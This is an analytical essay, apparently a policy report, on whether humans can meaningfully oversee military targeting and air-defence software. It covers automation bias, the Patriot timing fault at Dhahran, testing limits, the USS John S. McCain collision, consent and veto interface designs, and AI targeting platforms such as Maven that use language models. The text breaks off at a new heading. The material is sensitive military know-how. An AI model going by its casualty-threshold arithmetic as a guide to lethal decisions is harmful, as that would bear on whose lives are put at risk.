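Better software with hurried reviewers lets through fewer errors than the original software with careful ones, 8 rather than 20, but the hurried reviewers contribute very little. If each recommendation takes two minutes to review, 1,000 take about 33 hours. Careful reviewers then catch an error roughly every 67 minutes with the original software and every five and a half hours with the better software. Anyone would find it hard to stay alert for that long.

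Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a planned strike on a house, a wrong approval may kill a family, while a wrong rejection may only delay the attack until the next day. Rejecting eight sound strikes to stop one wrong one could then be justified. But when a missile is 30 seconds from a ship, wrongly rejecting a single recommendation to fire at it could result in the ship being sunk.

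The experiments suggest very different catch rates. If reviewers followed wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did, about 33 of the 50 errors would get through. At the rates in the West Point study, about 9 would get through if the reviewers were members of the public, and about 4 if they were cadets. These figures exclude threats the software never flagged, because those aren't among the 1,000 recommendations.

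### Is review worth having?

Skitka's results give good reason to think that review adds little. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always obeyed it would have scored 88. The students who also used their own judgment averaged 88.67. They caught almost six of the aid's 12 errors but got about five events wrong when the aid was right.

Reviewers also see only what the software shows them. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap" in which the software discards the alternatives before presenting a single best target.

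Reviewers may also have reasons not to object. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* argues that a commander who trusts their own judgment and gets it wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the AI can say they used the best tool available. An Israeli officer who used Lavender, a program that listed suspected militants in Gaza, described spending 20 seconds on each target and being no more than "a stamp of approval", according to Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much certainty commanders required. But a reviewer applying a lax standard won't stop many strikes either.

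Skitka's students, however, were beginners who also had to manage a joystick, and they were not rewarded for being right. Trained people with time to think can do much better. The cadets resisted wrong advice about 92% of the time, although this figure excludes mistakes that they and the AI both made.

An average catch rate can also understate how much harm reviewers prevent. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow software when many civilians might die. Suppose 10 of the 50 errors would each kill many people, and reviewers catch 9 of those and 21 of the other 40. Their catch rate is still 60%, but they have prevented most of the deaths.

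Reviewers add most when they have evidence that the software lacks. Captain Carlson of the Sides judged that Flight 655 was not a threat because he looked at its climb and its lack of radar signals instead of relying on the F-14 label. Suppose a reviewer judges all 1,000 cases from separate evidence, before seeing the software's answer, and is right 90% of the time about both good and bad targets. The reviewer would disagree with 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Someone could then look closely at those 140 cases without re-examining the other 860, only five of which would be wrong. There may be time to do this for a planned strike, but a ship's crew under missile attack would have to settle each disagreement in seconds.

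## Why do developers fail to foresee what their software will do?

Developers miss some errors because they design and test software for the conditions they expect, and crews then use it under other conditions. This happened at Dhahran in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed. Investigators traced the failure to the way the battery's computer stored one number.

### The clock at Dhahran

No Patriot fired at the Iraqi Scud that hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran on 25 February 1991, killing 28 soldiers and wounding another 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

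GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, explains why. Patriot's radar first searches a wide area. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the software predicts where the object will be next and looks only in a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the computer's clock.

The clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A binary computer can't store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. Patriot's computer cut the number short, losing about 0.000000095 seconds in every tenth of a second. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was about 0.34 seconds.

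GAO calculates that this error moved the range gate by 687 metres, which implies that the Scud was travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the gate would have moved only about 575 metres. Either shift was far too large for Patriot to track the Scud. Israeli data showed that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours, and Patriot lost its target when the shift reached 50%. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so it reached 50% after 20 hours and 250% after 100.

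Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, points out that the shortened number can't be the whole explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, which is still right if both clock readings are 0.34 seconds slow. According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling out after programmers adapted Patriot to track fast ballistic missiles. They added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it.

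Suppose two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours. If the software uses the old conversion for both, it subtracts 359,999.66 from 360,000.66 and correctly gets one second. If it uses the old conversion for the first pulse and the new one for the second, it subtracts 359,999.66 from 360,001.00 and gets 1.34 seconds. The programmers would have done less harm by leaving the old conversion everywhere. Skeel doesn't give a source for this history, but it explains something that GAO's account leaves out.

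The Army had also made a wrong assumption about running time. It designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, with batteries that would move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries generally stayed where they were. When the Israeli data reached the Army's Patriot office on 11 February, officials assumed that other users didn't run their systems for eight hours at a time.

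They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long, because they had never used the Israeli data to calculate it. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there.

The Patriot battery might have missed even with an accurate clock. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the evidence Patriot's project manager cited did not support the claim that the system had succeeded against 70% of Scuds.

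### Three explanations of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways that people can't easily follow, and tightly coupled if a small problem spreads before anyone can stop it. Managing such a system requires central control for speed, but the people on the spot also need freedom to act because they understand the problem best. It is hard to provide both.

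*Machine Failing* gives the example of a false alarm in 1979, when US warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. Data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. By chance, the last real messages were numbered 001 and the first training messages 002. A developer would be unlikely to plan a test for this combination of events.

Researchers of "high-reliability organisations", such as Todd LaPorte, are more optimistic. They have studied groups that use dangerous equipment with very few accidents, including the crews of US nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They attribute this safety record to habits such as learning from failures, deferring to whoever has the most expertise, and letting experienced operators depart from procedure when following it would cause harm.

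The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that both theories start too late, after the software is in use. The US military has typically bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials set requirements and a contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the product, in that order. Users give their views near the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding argues that this leads to confusing displays, hidden faults that users could have helped find, and known faults that nobody corrects. According to one study Ding cites, 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in military aviation are made at the concept stage.

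Ding uses Dhahran to illustrate this theory because the developers didn't know how long crews ran their computers. But the developers learned of users' experience two weeks before the attack and wrote a correction within five days. They also revised the software six times during the conflict, and if Skeel is right, one of those quick revisions created the fault.

The other theories also explain parts of the failure. US commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down, so the crucial data had to come from Israel. A high-reliability organisation would probably have looked harder for its own failures. Perrow's theory fits the mismatch between the two time conversions, each harmless when used alone.

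### Do Ding's cases support the theory?

Ding examines three accidents and one success. The best evidence comes from the development of Aegis, the combat system the USS Vincennes was using when it shot down an airliner in 1988. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers objected that space was limited, that operators might have too much to read and that the radar's height measurements might not be good enough. A supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for this feature. According to Jaffe, the Navy's review of the requirements was a single meeting of a few hours.

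Jaffe saw the need for this feature more than a decade before the crew of the Vincennes reported that a climbing airliner was descending. But Ding interviewed Jaffe in 2023, long after the accident had made this warning seem important. RCA may have rejected many other requests from engineers without harm.

The 2003 Patriot shootdowns support Ding's theory less clearly. Ding accepts that Perrow's theory fits the loss of the F/A-18, because two Patriot radars following the same aircraft could produce a false missile track, which would have been hard to predict. But the software's tendency to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles had appeared in tests, so the developers could have known about it. Ding also attributes their failure to correct it to the waterfall method. If Ding's theory can explain faults whether or not developers had heard about them, it is hard to say what evidence would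 count against it.

Ding blames the third accident, the 2017 collision of the USS John S. McCain, on a steering system whose designers got too little advice from sailors.

The successful case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which releases software in small steps and revises it with users. The airlift's 2,627 flights were more than the software could handle, and the software began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours, the developers had tested and installed several fixes while liaison officers told them what users needed. Ding argues that developers using the waterfall method could not have responded so quickly.

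The case shows that Kessel Run could repair its software quickly, but not that it could foresee problems. Ding also acknowledges that it was only one mission, and that a mistake might have left an aircraft without refuelling support but would not have fired a weapon. DOT&E's *Air Operations Center* reports that by fiscal 2024 the Air Force had still not run a dedicated operational test on the larger set of planning software that includes Kessel Run's products. There was too little evidence to judge the larger set's effectiveness.

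Four cases also can't show how much the development method matters. If 90% of military software came from the waterfall method, there would be a 73% chance that three randomly chosen accidents all involved it, even if the method made no difference. A better test would include waterfall systems with good safety records and step-by-step projects that failed.

The F-35 fighter may be an example of the latter. DOT&E reports that the aircraft's upgrades used to come through a programme called Continuous Capability Development and Delivery. In fiscal 2025, after the Pentagon had decided to replace that programme, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* found that the latest software for the aircraft's newest hardware was still unsuitable for dedicated operational testing. But many other things could have caused these problems.

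Ding makes a good case that developers should hear from users earlier. The evidence that this would prevent accidents is much weaker.

### Why tests miss faults

Suppose ten conditions affect a weapon system, such as the weather, the target's speed and the amount of jamming, and each has four possible values. There are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. At one test an hour, trying them all would take 120 years.

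Testers who choose combinations carefully can cover every possible pair of values in a few dozen tests, which would reveal many faults that depend on two conditions. The fault at Dhahran depended on running time and the target's speed, so this method could have found it. But testers would first have had to think of running time as a condition and to try more than a few hours, because Patriot would still have tracked the Scud after running for eight hours.

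Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. In 2003 Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights. To be 95% confident that a new version had a lower error rate, testers would need to see it handle about 60,000 flights without a mistake.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and recommends using simulations, which testers must keep checking against physical tests. Testers can easily run thousands of simulated engagements, but the results depend on the designers' assumptions. A simulation that restarted the clock before each engagement would not have revealed the timing error at Dhahran.

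Testing can also take so long that crews receive the software before it is finished. The Navy received the first destroyer with the newest version of Aegis in June 2023. According to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, the Navy expects to finish operational testing of that version in fiscal 2028, and there is not yet enough data to judge its effectiveness. In March 2025, testing of an older version on a cruiser ended early because the ship had mechanical and electrical problems.

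### What learned models add

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, but a learned model derives its rules from examples. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, warns that such models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. Training a model twice on the same examples can produce two different models.

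Suppose developers train a model to tell missile launchers from lorries. Most of the launcher photographs were taken at parades, on clean tarmac, and most of the lorry photographs on dirt roads. The model may learn to recognise the road surface instead of the vehicle. It would score well on other photographs from the same collection, but label a lorry on tarmac as a launcher. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a tester might not think to look for it.

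The data may also come from a different country, season or camera than the model will encounter in use. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that battlefield data will always be more varied than the sample used to build and check a system. Suppose a model is right about 98% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the test images are unfamiliar, it scores 96%. If half the images in a real war are unfamiliar, the same model scores 79%.

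Engineers can't look up a learned model's rules to predict where it will fail, so they depend more on finding the right test examples. A model may also give an unfamiliar object one of its usual labels without any sign that the object is new to it.

To address this, the Department of Defense's manual requires a separate set of test examples that developers never see, including some unlike the training data. This prevents developers from tuning a model to pass the test, but it can't ensure that testers include the kind of unfamiliar example that will matter in a war. As issued, the manual also excludes generative AI (such as language models) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) because methods for testing them were not ready.

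Holland Michel recommends distinguishing failures that developers know are possible from those they haven't imagined. If developers know that fog confuses a model, they can tell crews not to rely on it in fog. For failures nobody has imagined, crews need an independent way to check the model's answer. For example, a person who sees the photograph may easily notice that a supposed launcher is a lorry, which they couldn't tell from a launcher symbol on a map.

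### Finding faults sooner

Independent operational tests are useful despite their gaps. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* states that realistic conditions "routinely reveal" new ways for systems to fail. But the conditions have to be realistic. Three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, government auditors reported that crews in earlier Aegis tests could often predict roughly when a simulated threat would appear and from which direction. The Army added an endurance test for Patriot after Dhahran, by which time it already knew that long running times could cause problems.

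Early trials with users can reveal awkward displays and missing features, such as the one Jaffe wanted, but they are less useful for predicting how the next war will differ from the last. If Patriot's designers had asked crews in Europe how long they ran their computers, the crews would probably have said a few hours, which would have confirmed the designers' wrong assumption.

Incident reporting works best when crews also report small problems that cause no harm. The Israeli recorders showed the shift in the range gate while Patriot could still track its targets. But someone has to work out what a report implies and tell crews what to do. An instruction to restart the computer every eight hours would have been much more useful than a warning about very long run times. Official investigations may also overlook the developers. Ding notes that the 153-page report on the Vincennes never mentions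 RCA.

In a staged release, a few units try a new version before everyone else gets it. This limits the damage from a bad update, but a short trial will probably miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 hours of use, the chance that it appears while three batteries run continuously for two weeks is about 10%. Staging also delays good updates. At Dhahran the correction arrived a day late, and a trial elsewhere would have delayed it further.

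The Pentagon's newest rules favour frequent software releases. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction that took effect on 8 September, treats software as "never done" and calls for rapid user feedback, continuous testing and ways to return to an earlier version. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The instruction excludes research and prototype software until it enters acquisition or operational use. It addresses many of Ding's complaints about the waterfall method, but more frequent releases also give testers less time with each version. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* suggests letting results from developers' tests count towards operational findings earlier, which would save time but make the findings less independent.

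The instruction also encourages developers to use AI to write software. It classifies AI-generated code as "unverified input", and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Developers must record which models and important datasets they used. For software that contains AI, they must set performance targets, check performance against them before release and keep monitoring it in use. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, notes that developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes.

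Accountability may make reviewers more careful, but they still need to know where to look. If AI lets a team write ten times as much code, its reviewers may face the same pressure as an operator with too many targets to check. They could also miss a fault by examining only the changed lines. Patriot's new time conversion was correct, so reviewing it alone would not have revealed the mistake, which was that other parts of the program still used the old one. To find those parts, a reviewer would have had to search the whole program for every calculation that used the clock.

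## Can an interface let an operator understand and stop the system in time?

If developers and testers miss a fault, the operator's screen and controls provide the last chance to catch it before a weapon fires. How much they help depends partly on what the system does if the operator does nothing.

### Consent and veto

Designers can make a system wait for an operator's consent or make it act unless an operator vetoes. Patriot can work either way. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) describes Patriot's semi-automatic mode as management by consent and its automatic mode as management by exception.

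An operator may stay silent because they agree, because they are still checking, or because they never saw the alert. A veto system fires in all three cases, whereas a consent system fires only if the operator approves.

Suppose a crew gets 100 alerts, 90 for missiles and 10 for friendly aircraft, and is too busy to respond to a fifth of each. If the system needs the crew's consent to fire, 18 missiles get no interceptor. If it fires unless the crew vetoes, it fires at two friendly aircraft. If the proportions are reversed, two missiles get no interceptor under the consent rule, and the system fires at 18 friendly aircraft under the veto rule. The better default therefore depends on whether most alerts are for missiles or friendly aircraft, which can change within a day.

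Requiring an operator to approve strikes doesn't guarantee that the operator has thought about the target. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a US delegation's argument that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little or no judgment.

A veto can also leave the operator to take over the task. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) describes an "auto with veto" landing mode for unmanned vehicles, in which the operator can disconnect the autopilot but must then handle the landing. Similarly, an operator who vetoes an interceptor launch still has an object coming towards the ship, and less time to deal with it.

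### Forty seconds

Suppose a ship's software picks a target 40 seconds before it launches a missile. The operator takes 12 seconds to notice, 20 to check the target's identity, 5 to confirm by voice with a superior and 2 to press the veto button. These steps take 39 seconds in total, which leaves a margin of one second.

These invented figures are averages, and real times vary. If the four steps vary independently, with standard deviations of 4, 6, 2 and 0.5 seconds, the total has a standard deviation of 7.5 seconds, and the operator would miss the deadline about 45% of the time. Each time, a veto system would go ahead with a launch the operator was trying to stop, while a consent system with the same deadline would not fire at the missile.

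The time the crew takes in a real engagement may vary even more. For Patriot, Bertuccelli roughly estimates 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify it, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the interceptor's data.

A design change gives the operator more time only if the whole sequence finishes sooner or the deadline moves later. With a distinctive alarm, the operator might notice in 5 seconds instead of 12. A panel that shows the IFF reply, flight history and radar signals together might cut the identity check from 20 seconds to 14. A second crew member could make the voice call during that check.

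| Step | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the choice | 12 s | 5 s |
| Check identity | 20 s | 14 s |
| Confirm by voice | 5 s | During the identity check |
| Press the button | 2 s | 2 s |
| Time left | 1 s | 19 s |

If the times varied about as much as before, the operator would miss the deadline less than 1% of the time. A radar aircraft that spots a missile 15 seconds sooner would also give everyone 15 more seconds to respond.

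Other changes only move the delay. Sending the identity check to a command centre takes 20 seconds off the operator's workload, but if the centre takes 18 seconds to check and 4 to reply, the engagement takes two seconds longer. If software takes six seconds to generate a clearer explanation, it saves time only if it cuts the operator's reading by more than six seconds. An "Are you sure?" box would use up the one spare second in the original design.

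Before the battle, commanders can also write a rule that tells the software what to do. Applying the rule takes almost no time during the attack, but someone has to make the judgment before the target appears. Skipping the identity check would also save 20 seconds, but it would leave the operator little basis for a veto.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

Having time to act does little to help a crew that misunderstands its controls. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, 3 minutes and 19 seconds after its helmsman reported that the steering had failed. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary of the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings, reports that the steering had worked the whole time.

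The ship had a new touch-screen system for steering and speed. Miller, Rose and colleagues, writing for the news organisation ProPublica, report that it issued alerts 63 times that August, mostly about steering. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted the automated functions and ordered the crew to use a backup manual mode.

In the normal mode, steering could pass from one station to another only if sailors at both pressed a button. The backup mode let a single station take control, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. Sanchez had switched to the backup mode without realising that this removed a safeguard.

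The crew then made a series of mistakes:

1. Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling and told a second sailor, at the next station, to take over the ship's speed. During the handover, steering moved to the second station as well. Investigators never established who had pressed what.
2. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and at 5:20:39 a.m. he called out a loss of steering. Both sailors' screens showed which station had control, but only in a small box, in text slightly larger than 12-point type.
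3. The handover also separated the controls for the two propeller shafts. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only the left one without noticing, and the ship swung left.
4. At 5:23:01 a sailor at the rear steering station pressed a large red button that took control from every other station. Seconds later, someone on the bridge pressed the bridge's own red button, believing that it would send control to the rear. It took control back.
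5. The rear station regained control at 5:23:27, and the ships collided 31 seconds later.

The red button worked as its designers intended, but many of the crew had learned its function incorrectly, so two people trying to do the same thing undid each other's actions.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. According to Miller and colleagues, the NTSB also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy put more blame on the crew. It prosecuted Sanchez and the chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the system. The chief had received at most an hour's instruction on it. Both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

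Better training would have helped, but it is hard to blame only the crew, because the Navy's instructions were incomplete. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls Behind the Navy's Worst Maritime Accident in 40 Years* found that the technical manual never mentioned the button that joins the two shafts. The Navy later told the captain of every destroyer with the system to have one sailor steer and another control speed, as Sanchez had done. The NTSB recommended reserving the backup mode for emergencies.

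### What the Navy changed

The Navy surveyed its crews after the collision and decided to bring back physical throttles. The most common request was "just give us the throttles that we can use", according to an admiral quoted in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Engineers also began making screens more alike across ships, so that sailors who change ships can find the heading in the same place.

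In *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers after touch-screen system contributed to deadly collision*, Schogol (2019) reports that investigators believe physical throttles make it easier to tell whether the propellers are turning at the same speed. Such throttles might well have revealed the McCain's uneven thrust, but they would not have shown the helmsman that another station controlled the steering.

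Progress has been slow. The Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020, but in May 2023 sailors from the USS Fitzgerald were still training on shore for a version their ship did not yet have, according to *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023). In 2025 the USS Delbert D. Black became the first destroyer to receive new steering software written by the government. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) describes its crew practising on a replica bridge where instructors can simulate faults.

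Sullivan reports that engineers made upgrades based on earlier crews' feedback, so Jeffrey Ding's statement in *Machine Failing* that there was no evidence the redesign would draw on sailors' advice now looks too strong. But those crews commented on a system that was already largely built, which is close to what Ding criticises.

### What to put on the screen

A display that showed everything relevant would be unreadable. In *Applying Cognitive Work Analysis to Time Critical Targeting Functionality*, Means, Darling and Perron (2004) studied what to display in US Air Force software that pairs weapons with fleeting targets. They divided the work into goals, listed the decisions and information each goal required, and asked experts to rate how important each item was and how easy it should be to find. This is a sensible way to decide what goes on the main screen, although people don't always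 know which information would improve their decisions.

Seeing the runner-up among the rejected alternatives can show an operator that a choice was close. But *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) argues that when the correct option is usually at the top of a ranked list, people stop reading the rest and become a "rubber stamp". This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the evidence on automation bias. Reading alternatives also takes time. If each takes four seconds, reading three takes 12 of the operator's 40 seconds. Showing only the runner-up and the main reason for rejecting it would take less time.

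**Source and age of data.** The evidence for showing these comes from accidents. The crew of the USS Vincennes kept the label "F-14" for minutes based on one or two radio replies, and the USS Gettysburg's equipment sometimes displayed old IFF replies. A note such as "one reply, four minutes ago" might have prompted someone to query the aircraft again. On a screen with 40 tracks, showing both for every track would add 80 items, so it makes sense to show them only for the track the operator has selected.

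**Uncertainty.** In a 2014 doctoral thesis at Örebro University in Sweden, Helldin found that information about sensors' accuracy and uncertainty increased people's trust in a system but added to their workload and slowed their decisions. In the 40-second example, two extra seconds would be too many. A few broad categories would be quicker to read than a percentage, but either would mislead if the software's estimates were wrong. A 90% estimate is useful only if the software is right about nine times in ten when it gives that figure.

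A new target can replace the old one above the same "approve" button while the operator looks away, and research on pilots who missed mode changes suggests that a few altered characters are not enough warning. The display could highlight a new target and disable the button until the operator selects it. Highlighting every change in range and speed would make the new target hard to notice, because those numbers change constantly. Disabling the button also delays approval by a second or two, which could matter if the new target is a real missile.

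The McCain's small green text is good evidence that displaying the current mode does not ensure that people notice it. Before the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, a Patriot officer apparently made launchers ready without realising that the system would then fire by itself. A large label reading "WILL FIRE WITHOUT APPROVAL" takes up space but is easy to read. Crews may stop noticing a label that never changes, so it would help to play a sound when the mode changes. The label should show the mode for the selected track, because one system can be automatic for some tracks and manual for others.

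Every station should have the same stop control, and it should do the same thing at each one. On the McCain, "take control" meant different things depending on where the sailor stood. A weapon's stop button also needs a definite scope. It might cancel one launch, protect one track from all weapons, or turn off automatic firing. Protecting the selected track seems the best default, because cancelling one launch may let the software choose another weapon, while turning off automatic firing could leave the ship open to other missiles. A cover over the button would prevent accidental presses but add perhaps a second to deliberate ones.

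### An aid that blocks the weapon

Canada's defence research agency led the development of a much stricter design, the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement (APWE), which helps the crews of armed drones follow the procedure for a strike. In earlier trials, crews had lost track of what was happening and failed their missions.

APWE divides an engagement into ten steps. The crew completes a checklist to identify the target and asks a higher authority for permission to use force. The crew then plans the attack while the software estimates the harm to civilians. It asks for permission again before releasing the weapon, and somebody must keep the target in view throughout. A coloured board shows everyone which steps are complete and why a step has stalled. The authority can refuse a request and mark the checklist items that need correcting.

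The weapon stays locked until every step is complete, so it cannot fire if the crew or the authority does not respond. If the planned strike breaks the rules stored in the software, APWE blocks the launch and suggests an alternative, such as a non-lethal one. The ten-step process suits a strike that takes many minutes or hours to prepare, but it would be far too long for a ship's crew with 40 seconds to act.

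The main test took place in Australia in November 2018, during the military exercise Autonomous Warrior. APWE was part of a larger system through which one operator managed 17 unmanned vehicles. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) describes two sets of trials with seven military experts. In six live trials, the experts watched an experienced operator and rated the system. In seven simulated trials, they operated it themselves.

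The experts did well with the larger system, completing more than 92% of mission tasks on average and rating their own awareness of the situation as high, though they sometimes dropped less important tasks to keep up. They took about 100 seconds on average to respond to intruders. Four of the seven named APWE as one of the system's top three strengths, and one praised it because "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission".

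But these results provide little evidence about whether APWE prevents wrongful strikes. The organisers could not separate its effect from that of the other components. Pongracic and colleagues list the accuracy of weapon engagements among their measures but give no result for it. An article from the engineering society IEEE SMC (2024) states that a large military exercise "validated" the trust model behind APWE. If this means the 2018 exercise, "validated" is too strong, because the evidence was the opinions of seven people who had no version without APWE to compare it with. A better test would give similar crews the same missions with and without APWE, plant some mistaken identifications and count the wrongful strikes.

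APWE probably does prevent a crew from firing before it has permission, because the lock works whether or not anyone is paying attention. It can't ensure that the checklist answers are true. If a crew mistakes a farmer for a militant and ticks "identified", it can still complete the remaining steps without a problem. The authority offers some protection, but may be looking at the same video and the crew's own checklist. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado also carried out its required checks.

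### Explanations and trust

Much of the research on displays that show an autonomous system's reasoning measures whether people trust the system. In a 2016 experiment, Chen and colleagues found that people trusted a system more when its display showed its plans, its reasoning, and its predictions, including how uncertain those predictions were. This added trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the system too little before.

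Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers approve 85% of the sound ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A new explanation raises these rates to 95% and 50%, so reviewers approve 95 more sound recommendations and 5 more wrong ones. They make fewer mistakes overall, but they are no better at telling sound recommendations from wrong ones, because both approval rates rose by the same amount. If a wrongly approved strike does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected one, the explanation has made things worse.

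An explanation improves judgment when it gives people something they can check. "Hostile, 92% confidence, consistent with known attack profiles" gives the operator nothing specific to check. "Hostile because it is descending and has not answered IFF" makes two claims that the operator can compare with other instruments. The crew of the Vincennes could have checked the claim that the aircraft was descending against their own radar readings, which showed it climbing.

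The IEEE SMC article recommends giving explanations when the operator's workload allows. The workload may never allow it during a 40-second engagement, so the crew has to learn beforehand how the software reaches its conclusions and when it tends to be wrong.

### When a veto costs lives

The main objection to all these safeguards is that the incoming missile may be real, and a crew that hesitates or vetoes a correct launch can lose the ship. This problem is older than AI, and *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range.

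Bertuccelli estimates that failing to launch a Patriot could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people, and suggests this difference may be why crews kept using automatic mode despite knowing about false targets. If the figures are 1,000 and 10 deaths, and every shot hits, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a real missile is above 1%.

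That threshold depends heavily on the assumed deaths. The Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran killed 28 people and the Tornado carried two, which gives a threshold of about 7%. If the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people, like the one the Vincennes shot down, the threshold is 91%. A crew can't sensibly use the same default for a fast object over a battlefield and a slow one near an airport.

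The value of a veto also depends on how many launches would be mistakes. Suppose an operator reviews 100 planned launches and stops 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Each missile would kill 28 people, and each friendly aircraft carries two. If 90 of the targets are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft, the vetoes save 12 lives but lead to 126 deaths. If only 10 are missiles, the vetoes save 108 lives and lead to 14 deaths. The objection is therefore strong during a heavy missile attack and weak when most of the objects in the sky are friendly.

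As a compromise, Patriot crews now typically require an operator's consent to fire at some kinds of target and allow automatic fire at others. But this works only if the software classifies the target correctly, and Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado as a kind of missile that crews now typically leave to automatic mode.

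## Do AI targeting platforms leave people a real choice?

Staff who plan a strike on a building usually set their own pace, unlike a ship's crew under missile attack, so in principle they have time to check the strike properly. But the time available for each target depends on how many targets commanders want to strike and how many people review them. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, has made it possible to strike far more targets.

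### From detection to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, an American data company, took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the resulting platform.

Maven first combines data on a single map. Analysts had previously consulted several separate systems and sometimes compared printouts. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources. Computer-vision models then search satellite images and drone video for possible targets and mark each one with a labelled yellow box. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels.

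Once a Maven user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. This is a version of the weapon-target pairing problem, but public accounts don't include Maven's formula or weights. The user can order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen.

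*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven also suggests munitions and directions of attack. Commanders can ask for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Anthropic's language model Claude was added to the system in late 2024. Analysts can ask such a model about the battlefield, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections, or request possible courses of action. CSIS cites an unnamed official who credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

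Accounts differ on Claude's part in choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls it an add-on, partly because Maven could combine data and assess damage before language models existed. The narrower description is probably right, though even sorting affects which targets an officer reads about first.

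The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over permitted uses. Maven now includes Grok, another company's model, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

### Where a person acts

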